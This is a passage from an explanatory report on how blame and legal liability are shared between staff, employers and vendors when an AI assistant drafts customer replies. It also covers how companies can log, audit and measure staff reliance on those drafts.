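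The speaker's share of the blame depends on facts that the customer never sees. The speaker may have had no way to check the draft, because the company moved its policies into the assistant and the screen showed only the draft. The speaker may have ignored an obvious sign of the error, such as the words "within 30 days" in a policy extract beside the draft. Or the speaker may have remembered the real limit but sent the draft anyway, after receiving a written warning the month before for rewriting the assistant's suggestions.

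### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if they had control (they could have acted differently) and knowledge (they knew, or should have known, what was wrong). Ordinary people seem to reason similarly. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. Participants judged whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to prevent it, then divided the fault. In 84% of comparisons, the party that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault as the other, compared with 58% expected if the shares were shuffled at random.

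A speaker always has some control, because the draft isn't sent until the speaker sends it. But a speaker who can see only the draft has no reason to doubt it, and so lacks knowledge. If the 30-day rule is shown beside the draft, the speaker has both control and knowledge, although someone who decides in six to eight seconds can easily miss a line of text.

The speaker who had received a warning knew that the draft was wrong but risked punishment for correcting it. The speaker still had some control, and could have offered to ask a supervisor. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) points out that people blame someone less when orders or a narrow role leave that person little choice. Its example is Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the mechanics received less blame than the executives who had pressured them.

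The employer controlled nearly everything around the draft. It chose the tool, supplied the documents, set the number of simultaneous chats and decided whether to discipline people for editing. It didn't know about this draft, but it could have asked the assistant a few hundred test questions and found out how often it misstated the returns policy.

The vendor's responsibility depends on where the error began. If the shop supplied the correct policy and the model wrote "90 days" anyway, the vendor's system failed at its main task. If the shop left an old promotional page with a 90-day offer among its documents, the system found and repeated what the shop had given it. The vendor could still have designed the software to flag conflicting documents.

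### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often goes to the person closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Elish argues that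 the operators' mistakes alone don't explain the accident.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a closer parallel to live assistance because of how regulators certified the autopilot. They counted it as working correctly if it gave the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. The certification didn't cover failures in the handover, so on paper only the pilots could have failed. A vendor creates the same effect by describing its assistant as a drafting aid. Since the speaker can edit every draft, any wrong draft that reaches a customer counts as the speaker's failure to review it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a medical example in which a chatbot recommends an unsuitable medicine and the nurse who was supposed to check it gets the blame.

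Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. Investigators traced this to a software fault, and the lawsuits were brought against the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.

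The speaker who could see only the draft was in much the same position as those technicians. But nobody spends months investigating a £40 refund, and a quality reviewer who listens to the recording without checking what was on the screen will find only a speaker giving a customer the wrong date. Elish's cases are a few famous accidents chosen to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens.

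### Is there a responsibility gap?

If the speaker is not to blame, it may seem that nobody is. Nyilasy and colleagues trace the term *responsibility gap* to a 2004 paper by Matthias and describe it as the apparent impossibility of assigning responsibility because an AI is opaque. The argument applies the two conditions for blame to a system that learns. Because its behaviour comes from training rather than a programmer's instructions, neither its makers nor its users can predict a particular output. In the kettle case, nobody at the vendor or the shop decided to tell the customer "90 days". The harm is real, but no one seems to have had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame.

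The usual reply is that someone can be to blame for an accident without having predicted that particular accident. A haulage company that makes its drivers work eighteen-hour shifts can know that crashes will become more likely, even if it can't know which drivers will crash. Similarly, an employer that gives each speaker three chats at once, pays by the chat and hides the policy can expect some wrong drafts to reach customers. It chose the tool, the workload and the targets, and could have changed any of them. On this view there is no gap in responsibility in the kettle case, because whoever made those choices months earlier is responsible, even though they never spoke to the customer.

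This reply is convincing when an employer ignored a risk it could have measured. It is weaker when the employer tested the assistant thoroughly, gave staff time to check, and a rare error still got through. In that case, perhaps no one deserves blame. Nyilasy and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, "responsibility abundance", in which so many people could be responsible that each can blame someone else. Whichever description is right, someone still has to decide who pays the £40.

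### What the employer owes the customer

A customer can recover money without a court deciding who is most to blame. In most legal systems, an employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two and treated the employer as 64% at fault, above the state's 60% threshold for having to pay all the damages.

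This rule works less well when the speaker isn't an employee. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes the customer service workers in a field experiment at Taobao as independent gig workers on piece rates. Companies generally don't have the same liability for the wrongs of independent contractors as for those of employees. A customer might still succeed by arguing that the company was itself careless or had presented the worker as speaking for it.

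The kettle case best fits the wrong of negligent misstatement, also called negligent misrepresentation. The customer has to show that the shop owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, that they reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Most of this is easy to prove here, since the message was false and the customer waited because of it.

Carelessness is a harder question, and the answer depends on the version of the case. If the speaker ignored the rule on the screen, they were careless and the employer has to pay. If the speaker could see only the draft, they were not careless, and the customer would have to show that the shop itself had failed to check its assistant. If everyone took reasonable care, a negligence claim could fail. The customer would then need another argument, such as that the message was a promise that bound the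 shop, or that consumer law gives a right to a remedy regardless of what anyone said.

### When a chatbot speaks directly to the customer

The best-known ruling on a false statement by a company's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The AI was a chatbot that wrote to the customer directly, with no human speaker involved. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the real policy, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars, applied within the 90 days and received no refund.

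Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because customers have no reason to think that one part of a website is more accurate than another. It calculated the correct price as $979.48 and awarded the difference between that and what Moffatt had paid, $650.88, plus interest and fees.

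The decision doesn't bind other courts. In a message to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem superficial. Still, it would be odd if a company were responsible for a chatbot's words but not for the same words from an employee. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. A customer could make the same argument about a live AI assistant when the speaker did nothing wrong.

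Customers can prove what a chatbot wrote more easily than what an employee said aloud. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Moffatt had also telephoned an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking, but the tribunal had no evidence of whether that employee mentioned applying after travel. In the kettle case, a customer who received the 90-day promise in a chat could show the message, while a caller would have to rely on the shop's recording.

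The human also gives the company a new defence, because it can argue that it took reasonable care by having a trained person review every answer. The strength of that defence should depend on what the person could check, and it would be very weak if the screen showed only the draft.

### What the vendor owes the employer

Once the shop has repaid the customer, it may want to recover the money from the vendor. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies can agree in their contract how to share the risk, or negotiate after something goes wrong. The contract might limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees, or require the shop to have a human approve every message. The approval requirement can protect the vendor legally even if the shop doesn't give its staff enough time to review the messages. The customer hasn't signed this contract, so the contract normally can't take away the customer's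 claim against the shop.

Some laws directly divide responsibility between the companies. A Colorado law passed in 2026 divides it between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination cases about consequential decisions that certain automated tools influenced. It wouldn't apply to a misquoted returns policy.

If a customer sued the vendor, the vendor might borrow an argument from American drug cases. Under the *learned-intermediary rule*, the manufacturer of a prescription medicine can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who decides whether the medicine suits the patient. The vendor could argue that it had warned the shop and its staff that drafts may be wrong, and that staff could change a draft before it reached the customer. The rule concerns medicines, so a court would have to extend it to cover the software.

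The comparison with a doctor is weak for most speakers. A doctor has years of training, can examine the patient and is free to prescribe something else. The speaker may have a few seconds to decide and no access to the policy. A general notice that AI can make mistakes gives the speaker less to act on than a list of known side effects gives a doctor. The employer is a better candidate for the intermediary, because it can test the product, compare it with others and decide where to use it. On that reading, the rule would protect the vendor but move the duty to the employer, not the speaker.

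### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system performs, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and inform workers before using it in the workplace. They must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Staff do not have that authority if their employer disciplines them for departing from the system's suggestions.

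These duties apply only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. They include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or prioritise ambulance dispatch, so the Copenhagen alerts would probably qualify today. An assistant that drafts replies about refunds isn't listed. A tutoring assistant could be covered if it assesses what students have learned and uses the result to steer their lessons. Software that evaluates workers is also listed, so a contact centre's tool might be high-risk when it scores the speaker but not when it advises them.

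None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Providers and deployers, including ordinary contact centres, must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with these systems. Training alone may not achieve much, since the doctors in Pakistan repeated planted errors even after a 20-hour course.

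### European product liability

A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software, without proving that anyone was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive also covers some damage to property and data, but not the customer's £40.

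The directive matters more for emergency calls. If a defective dispatch assistant contributed to a patient's injury, the vendor couldn't reduce what it owed the patient by showing that the dispatcher should have caught the mistake. This removes much of the vendor's legal benefit from having a human to blame. The patient would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although the directive makes both easier in technically complex cases.

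For purely financial losses, customers still depend on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. In October 2026, lawmakers were divided over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

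### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Studies of how people assign blame have mostly used imaginary cases about doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed about 1,350 responses. Each participant read about a cancer patient whose doctor consulted an AI on the dose of a medicine. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted the advice or chose the other dose. In every version, the patient came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

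For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries, so the researchers also surveyed 248 German doctors. Higher ratings in the table mean that participants judged the decision more reasonable, which implies less risk of liability.

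| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among doctors who gave the same dose, Americans in 2020 rated those who had the AI's support 1.22 points higher, whichever dose they gave. In 2023 the difference was only 0.42 points. People may have become less impressed by AI in the meantime, but the two studies recruited participants through different companies, which could also explain the change. When the dose was unusual, the AI's support raised ratings from German doctors by 0.76 points, but ratings from German adults by only 0.07.

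Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against radiologists over missed abnormalities. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share siding with the patient fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed. When both had missed it, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share from a half to a third.

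Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 people, published in March 2026. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist overruled it, and the patient suffered the same injury. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had also examined the scan before seeing the warning.

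### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

In these experiments, a doctor was held responsible from the start. Results are mixed when people can choose whether to hold a human or an AI responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues ran four experiments in which about 1,800 people imagined a bank's lending team making a harmful mistake that was not clearly any one member's fault. Participants assigned a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI instead of another person. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers think this is because people see an AI as having less freedom to choose, so they expect the human to have stepped in.

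People can still blame the AI more than the human. In an experiment with 50 people, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found an average blame rating of 78.4 for an AI system and 45 for its user. Both results can hold because the lending study compared humans who had different teammates, while this one compared a human with the AI.

An assistant is also more of an adviser than a teammate, and the difference between human and AI advisers seems small. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examined people who had followed advice to act selfishly. Observers gave a human adviser a responsibility score of 37.8 and an AI adviser 35.7. They did not punish the person who followed the advice any less when it came from a human. A speaker who repeats an AI's mistake may therefore receive about as much blame as one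 who repeats a supervisor's.

An AI can't pay compensation, so a court has to assign any blame people place on it to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people would reassign that blame. About 36% of their participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again between the company that deployed it, the user and the victim. One participant, who had first given the AI 15%, lowered the company's share from 40% to 30% and raised the user's from 35% to 45% and the victim's from 10% to 25%.

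In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. Much of this was simple rescaling, in which everyone's share grew in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgements blame moved towards the user or the victim beyond that. In live assistance the user is the speaker, and the employer usually has to pay the speaker's share. Blame that moves to the victim does more damage, because it reduces the customer's compensation and in some American states can eliminate it. In the kettle case, this would happen if a juror thought the customer should have read the returns policy. Blame moved to the victim beyond simple rescaling in 13 judgements.

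### The speaker's bind

Following wrong AI advice doesn't reliably protect a professional from blame. In the Brown University study, half of the participants sided against a radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI. Many more did so when the radiologist had rejected correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the same problem in malpractice law, where a doctor may be liable for following an incorrect recommendation or for disregarding a correct one. It also cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

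This gives people a reason to follow advice that they doubt. Suppose a speaker would receive two units of blame for sending a wrong draft, because the system had suggested it, and five units for replacing a correct draft with a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that the draft is wrong, correcting it is the safer choice for the speaker only when:

2*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 5/7

The speaker would have to be more than 71% sure that the draft was wrong before correcting it. A speaker who is 60% sure would serve the customer better by giving their own answer, but would be safer sending the draft. The numbers are invented, but any extra penalty for disagreeing with the assistant raises the threshold above 50%, and a manager who disciplines people for editing raises it further.

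In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study on psychiatry, doctors feared legal trouble if they departed from an AI's recommendation, and some also expected to be blamed for its mistakes. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible when an AI only assists, and that doctors could eventually be negligent for not using an accurate tool.

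Jurors may not judge contact-centre staff as they judge doctors. They expect a doctor to have expertise of their own, and may expect less of someone who answers product questions. The damages are also smaller, and the speaker is more likely to lose a bonus or get a warning than to be sued. That could make the bind worse, because a manager can discipline someone without hearing evidence about the assistant's error rate or what the speaker could see.

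In the Penn State study, people were more forgiving when the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Asking speakers for their own answer before showing them the AI's draft could therefore protect them from blame as well as from overreliance. But if the company made this compulsory and staff rushed through it, the step would protect the company's reputation without getting staff to think about their answers.

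### Dividing the duties

A reasonable way to share responsibility is to give each party duties that match what it can see and change. However responsibility is divided, the employer should repay the customer first and argue with the vendor afterwards, because the customer can't find out where the error began.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The customer's words, the draft and anything shown beside it | The words that reach the customer | Correct contradictions that are noticeable in the time available; tell the customer when something needs checking |
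| Employer | Its policies, staff workloads, complaints and results across many conversations | Documents, targets, disciplinary rules and the choice of tool | Keep documents correct; give staff time and authority to reject drafts; repay customers |
| Vendor | The system's design, its test results and failures at other clients | The model, the search and the display | Test the system; tell clients about known weaknesses and updates; show the source of each draft |

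Under this division, the speaker who could see only the draft did nothing wrong. The employer was at fault for hiding the policy, and the vendor shares the fault if its software invented the 90 days. The speaker who ignored the rule on the screen is partly to blame, though the employer still pays. When the speaker knew the rule but feared discipline, the managers who made it risky to correct an error bear most of the responsibility.

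The main objection is that the employer decides what everyone else can see and change. A shop could add a link to its full returns policy under every draft and then argue that the speaker had the correct rule available. Nobody would have time to read the policy during a chat, but the duty would formally have moved to the speaker, which recreates the moral crumple zone. An employer could also avoid learning about errors by not checking for them.

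The division of responsibility therefore has to depend on what people could realistically do and what a company could have discovered at a reasonable cost. One test would be to give several competent speakers the same screen and workload. If most of them sent the wrong draft, it would be unfair to single out the speaker whose customer lost money. If nearly all of them caught the error, that speaker has more to explain. The test can mislead when a workforce has stopped reading drafts, because nearly everyone would miss the error and each speaker could use the others' carelessness as an excuse.

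## What to record and measure

To judge what a speaker could reasonably have noticed, a company needs to know what was on the speaker's screen. A recording of the call or a copy of the chat doesn't show this.

### Reconstructing one false statement

When the shop refuses the refund on day 52, an investigator has to find out where "90 days" came from. The evidence will be spread across the shop's systems and the vendor's, so both should attach the same identifier to each suggestion and use the same clock.

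| What to record | What it could reveal about the 90-day promise |
|---|---|
| The customer's words, as the assistant received them | Whether the assistant was answering the right question |
| The documents and customer records that the search returned | Whether the assistant found the 30-day rule or an old promotional page |
| The versions of the model, its instructions and the shop's documents | Whether a recent update introduced the error |
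| Everything on the speaker's screen, with times | Whether the 30-day rule was visible, and for how long |
| The speaker's clicks, edits and searches, and the number of open chats | Whether the speaker checked the draft or had time to |
| The message sent, or the audio of the call | What the customer was actually told |
| Later contacts, complaints, returns and refunds | What the mistake cost the customer |

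The company has to save the exact text of each suggestion, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The software also changes. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government unit that builds AI tools, says in *i.AI's approach to evaluation* that its products change constantly. An investigator who tests the assistant later may get the correct 30-day answer and wrongly conclude that the speaker invented the 90 days.

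Suggestions the speaker ignored and drafts that arrived too late to appear also belong in the record. Without them, nobody can count how often people rejected good advice.

Taobao's activity logs record when staff clicked, typed or opened a customer's order history, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. A similar log at the shop could show that the speaker never opened the returns policy, but not whether someone who opened it had read it. The log also wouldn't show why a speaker who knew the real limit sent the wrong draft. To learn that, the investigator needs the written warning the speaker received for editing suggestions.

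The shop also has to keep the record long enough. If it deletes its logs after 30 days, it will have no record when the customer returns on day 52. But the logs contain customers' personal details, so keeping them forever creates a privacy risk. One compromise is to keep full records for as long as customers can normally complain, and only totals after that.

### Matching a spoken reply to a suggestion

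There is no click to record on a call, but software can compare a card with what the speaker said in the 30 seconds after it appeared. Comparing facts and decisions works better than comparing wording, because a speaker who paraphrases "refunds take five working days" will probably keep the number.

A language model can make this comparison, but people need to check a sample of its judgements. Researchers did this for a related task in Alibaba's second experiment, where a model rated staff messages for qualities such as empathy and initiative. Two research assistants labelled 500 chats without seeing the model's ratings, and the model agreed with their final labels more than 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was above 0.8. These were typed chats, so the figures don't show how well a model would match speech to suggestions.

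Even 85% accuracy could produce many false matches. Suppose speakers use the card in 200 of 1,000 replies, and the software correctly classifies 85% of the replies that use the card and 85% of those that don't. It will find 170 of the 200 real uses but also report 120 uses among the other 800 replies, so only 59% of the reported matches will be real.

A correct match can still be a coincidence, because the speaker may already have known the answer. To estimate how often this happens, the company can have the assistant write some suggestions without displaying them, then count how often speakers say the same thing. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers often chose the patient the model recommended even when they couldn't see its advice. Counting every agreement as a result of the advice would have greatly exaggerated its influence.

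Matching a speaker's words to a suggestion is more reliable when the suggestion contains an unusual error. If the shop's real limit is 30 days, but the card shows "90 days" and the speaker says "90 days" ten seconds later, the card is the likely source. The speaker could also have picked up the wrong number from yesterday's card, so the investigator should also check earlier suggestions.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

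Imagine that the acceptance rate at the shop rises from 60% to 85% over three months. The vendor may have improved the assistant, or staff may have stopped reading its drafts. In either case, staff accept 850 of every 1,000 suggestions:

| | Better assistant | Less checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 2 | 80 |
| Right suggestions accepted | 848 | 770 |

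A manager who sees only the acceptance rate can't tell whether two customers or 80 received wrong information. A falling rate could mean that staff have become unreasonably suspicious of the assistant, or that they have noticed a real problem. *CAIA in Practice* (2026), a field study of an assistant for online counsellors, found that errors quickly undermined trust and may have distorted how much counsellors used the tool.

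To separate these cases, reviewers have to decide which suggestions were wrong, and one overall mark may not be enough. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes six criteria for judging answers from the British government's chatbot, including whether an answer follows the retrieved documents, gets its facts right and includes all the necessary details. A refusal based on the 14-day rule would follow the retrieved document but omit the rule for faulty goods.

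One favourable measure can hide a tool's other failures. i.AI's *Building better frontline services* reports that Medguard, a research system for checking prescriptions, detected every known prescribing problem in 277 cases reviewed by experts. But it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases, mainly because it reasoned poorly about the patient's circumstances.

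### Measures to use instead

Once reviewers have marked a sample, the company can report how often speakers accept right suggestions and how often they accept wrong ones. Ideally, speakers accept right suggestions far more often. Beside the catch rate, the company should report how many correct suggestions speakers ignored, counting safety warnings separately from routine drafts.

Decision time is the interval between a suggestion's appearance and the speaker's response to it. A short decision time may reflect expertise, so the average alone isn't very informative. Comparing decision times and acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions is more useful. If neither differs, speakers probably aren't noticing the errors.

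The purpose of an edit matters more than its size. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that tutors in the British trial sent 76.4% of drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. The smallest edits almost always removed or changed an emoji. But correcting the highest common factor of 6 and 9 from 2 to 3 also changes one character, and replacing "14 days" with "30 days" changes two. Reviewers should therefore record whether an edit corrected a fact, changed the decision, adapted the reply to the person or only altered the tone.

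The company has to choose one period for counting repeat contacts and keep to it. Alibaba's researchers counted returns within three days in one experiment and seven days in the other, so the rates of 38% and 43% aren't directly comparable. Reviewers should also note why customers came back, since a question about when a refund will arrive differs from a complaint that the shop wrongly refused one.

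All these results need breaking down by skill and workload, because an average can hide losses among the best staff or during busy hours. But comparing the raw results of strong and weak staff can mislead. Ni and colleagues note that Taobao's system used past performance when assigning customers, so the groups may have faced different problems even within the same broad category. It is fairer to compare people of similar skill with and without the assistant.

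### How many suggestions to audit

Wrong suggestions may be rare, which makes the catch rate expensive to measure. The number of wrong suggestions needed is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected catch rate, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points:

*n* = 3.84 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² = 96

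If 1% of suggestions are wrong, reviewers will have to audit about 9,600 to find 96 wrong ones. At three minutes each, that takes 480 hours. Halving the margin of error to five points quadruples the number of suggestions to audit, to about 38,400.

Measuring an individual speaker's catch rate through ordinary audits is nearly impossible. A speaker who sees 40 suggestions a day for 240 days sees 9,600 in a year. Reviewers would have to check all of them to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points, and the speaker's habits might have changed by then.

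The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If 60 of the 96 come from the same outdated returns policy, they mostly show how well staff recognise that one mistake. The company would need more examples to learn about other kinds of error.

Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the measured catch rate. Suppose they correctly identify all 96 wrong suggestions but also mark 1% of the 9,504 right ones as wrong. They will then have marked 191 suggestions as wrong, about half of them incorrectly. If speakers reject 50% of the wrong suggestions and 10% of the right ones, the measured catch rate will be about 30% instead of 50%. A second reviewer should therefore confirm that each suggestion marked wrong really is wrong before it enters the calculation.

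A company can save work by using software to select suspicious suggestions for review. If the software flags 5,000 of 100,000 suggestions, including 700 of the 1,000 wrong ones, reviewers would need to check about 690 flagged suggestions to find 96 errors. But the 300 unflagged errors may be the most plausible ones, which speakers also tend to miss. To correct for this, reviewers also need to check a smaller random sample of unflagged suggestions, and the company has to weight the results from each group by the group's true size.

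### Planting test errors

A company can plant wrong suggestions instead of searching for rare errors. It then needs only about 96 of them for the same precision, because it already knows they are wrong. It should mix in correct suggestions too, so that someone who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score.

When a test plants an error in the AI's advice during a chat, the software has to hold everything the speaker writes until it has revealed the test and supplied a correct draft. If it blocked only the planted text, a speaker who believed the error might retype it in different words and send it to the customer. Software can't take back a sentence spoken on the telephone, so telephone tests belong in simulated calls.

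Simulations also let the company vary the difficulty. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes an evaluation in Los Angeles that combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers, who help people claim public benefits. The chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest client scenarios. Caseworkers' use of the chatbot tended to decline during the pilot, which the trial couldn't have shown.

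People may be more careful in a simulation than with a real customer and others waiting. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, particularly if the person writing them has little time. The best test errors are real mistakes from past audits, placed in new conversations. They should be rare, because speakers who expect an error in every third draft will read more carefully than usual.

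Tests give speakers immediate feedback, which few of them get from real conversations. But test scores are a poor basis for discipline. If a person catches five of ten test errors, the margin of error on that 50% catch rate is about 31 points either way, so a bad score may be mostly bad luck. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when, and the time they spend on tests shouldn't reduce their pay.

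### Withholding suggestions and switching the assistant off

Catching errors doesn't prove that an assistant is useful overall. To measure its benefit, a company can let the assistant write every suggestion but hide a random share from speakers, as the Copenhagen trial did with alerts. If the conversations are otherwise similar, differences in the results show the effect of displaying suggestions. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises evaluators to consider experiments first, and other methods if experiments aren't feasible.

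Detecting a small effect requires many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in a repeat-contact rate of 38%, a company would need about 37,000 chats with suggestions and 37,000 without. Taobao received about 400,000 requests for after-sales chats a day during its first experiment, so it could collect that many within hours. A shop with 100 chats a day would need two years, and by then it would probably have replaced the assistant. The shop could instead look for larger effects or measure something that varies less.

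Withholding advice from some people in a trial is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the advice helps. A company that gives an untested assistant to everyone is also experimenting on its customers, but without a comparison group it could use to detect harm. But once there is good evidence that a warning prevents injuries, it is wrong to hide the warning to measure its effect more precisely. In high-risk settings, people independent of the project should review results during the trial and be able to stop it.

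To test whether people have lost skill, a company needs planned periods without the assistant. Hiding suggestions isn't enough, because a speaker still works with the assistant for most of the day. The software outages in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave a rough version of this test, but they were unplanned. A company could randomly choose a few speakers to work unaided for a morning each month, then compare their work with that of colleagues who still have the assistant and with their own earlier unaided work.

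Customers may wait longer during these periods, and staff on bonuses may earn less. The company should schedule extra people, protect pay and let speakers ask a supervisor for help. On an emergency line, where a caller could die because a dispatcher missed a cue, simulated calls are a better way to test unaided skill.

### A second person approves the answer

Citizens Advice, a British network of charities that helps people with problems such as debt, housing and benefits, has tried having a supervisor check the AI's answers before the speaker uses them. i.AI and the network's offices in Greater Manchester developed the assistant, Caddy, together.

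During a client's call or chat, the adviser types a question into Caddy, an AI tool that searches trusted websites and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add comments. According to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the answer to the client.

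The government's summary, *Caddy*, reports initial results from a randomised trial. Supervisors could pass on 80% of Caddy's answers without changes, and advisers received a checked answer in about four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from more than 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

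The government's summary presents the last result as problems resolved, but UKAuthority's wording shows that it is based on advisers' own reports. The film-trivia experiments showed that confidence is weak evidence of quality. The published summaries don't report how many approved answers were wrong or what later happened to clients.

Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* concludes from supervisors' 80% approval rate that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. That would follow only if supervisors approved every right answer and rejected every wrong one. If 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong and supervisors rejected 200 at random, the approval rate would still be 80%, but 160 of the approved answers would be wrong.

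A second check helps most when the two people notice different mistakes. If the supervisor catches 50% of errors and the adviser independently catches 40% of the rest, 30% will reach the client. If the adviser trusts the supervisor's approval and stops checking, 50% will. The supervisor also hasn't spoken to the client, so if the adviser asks "Can the customer return a kettle after 19 days?" without mentioning that the kettle is cracked, the supervisor may approve an answer to the wrong question. Stanford's account reports that vague questions lowered the quality of Caddy's answers.

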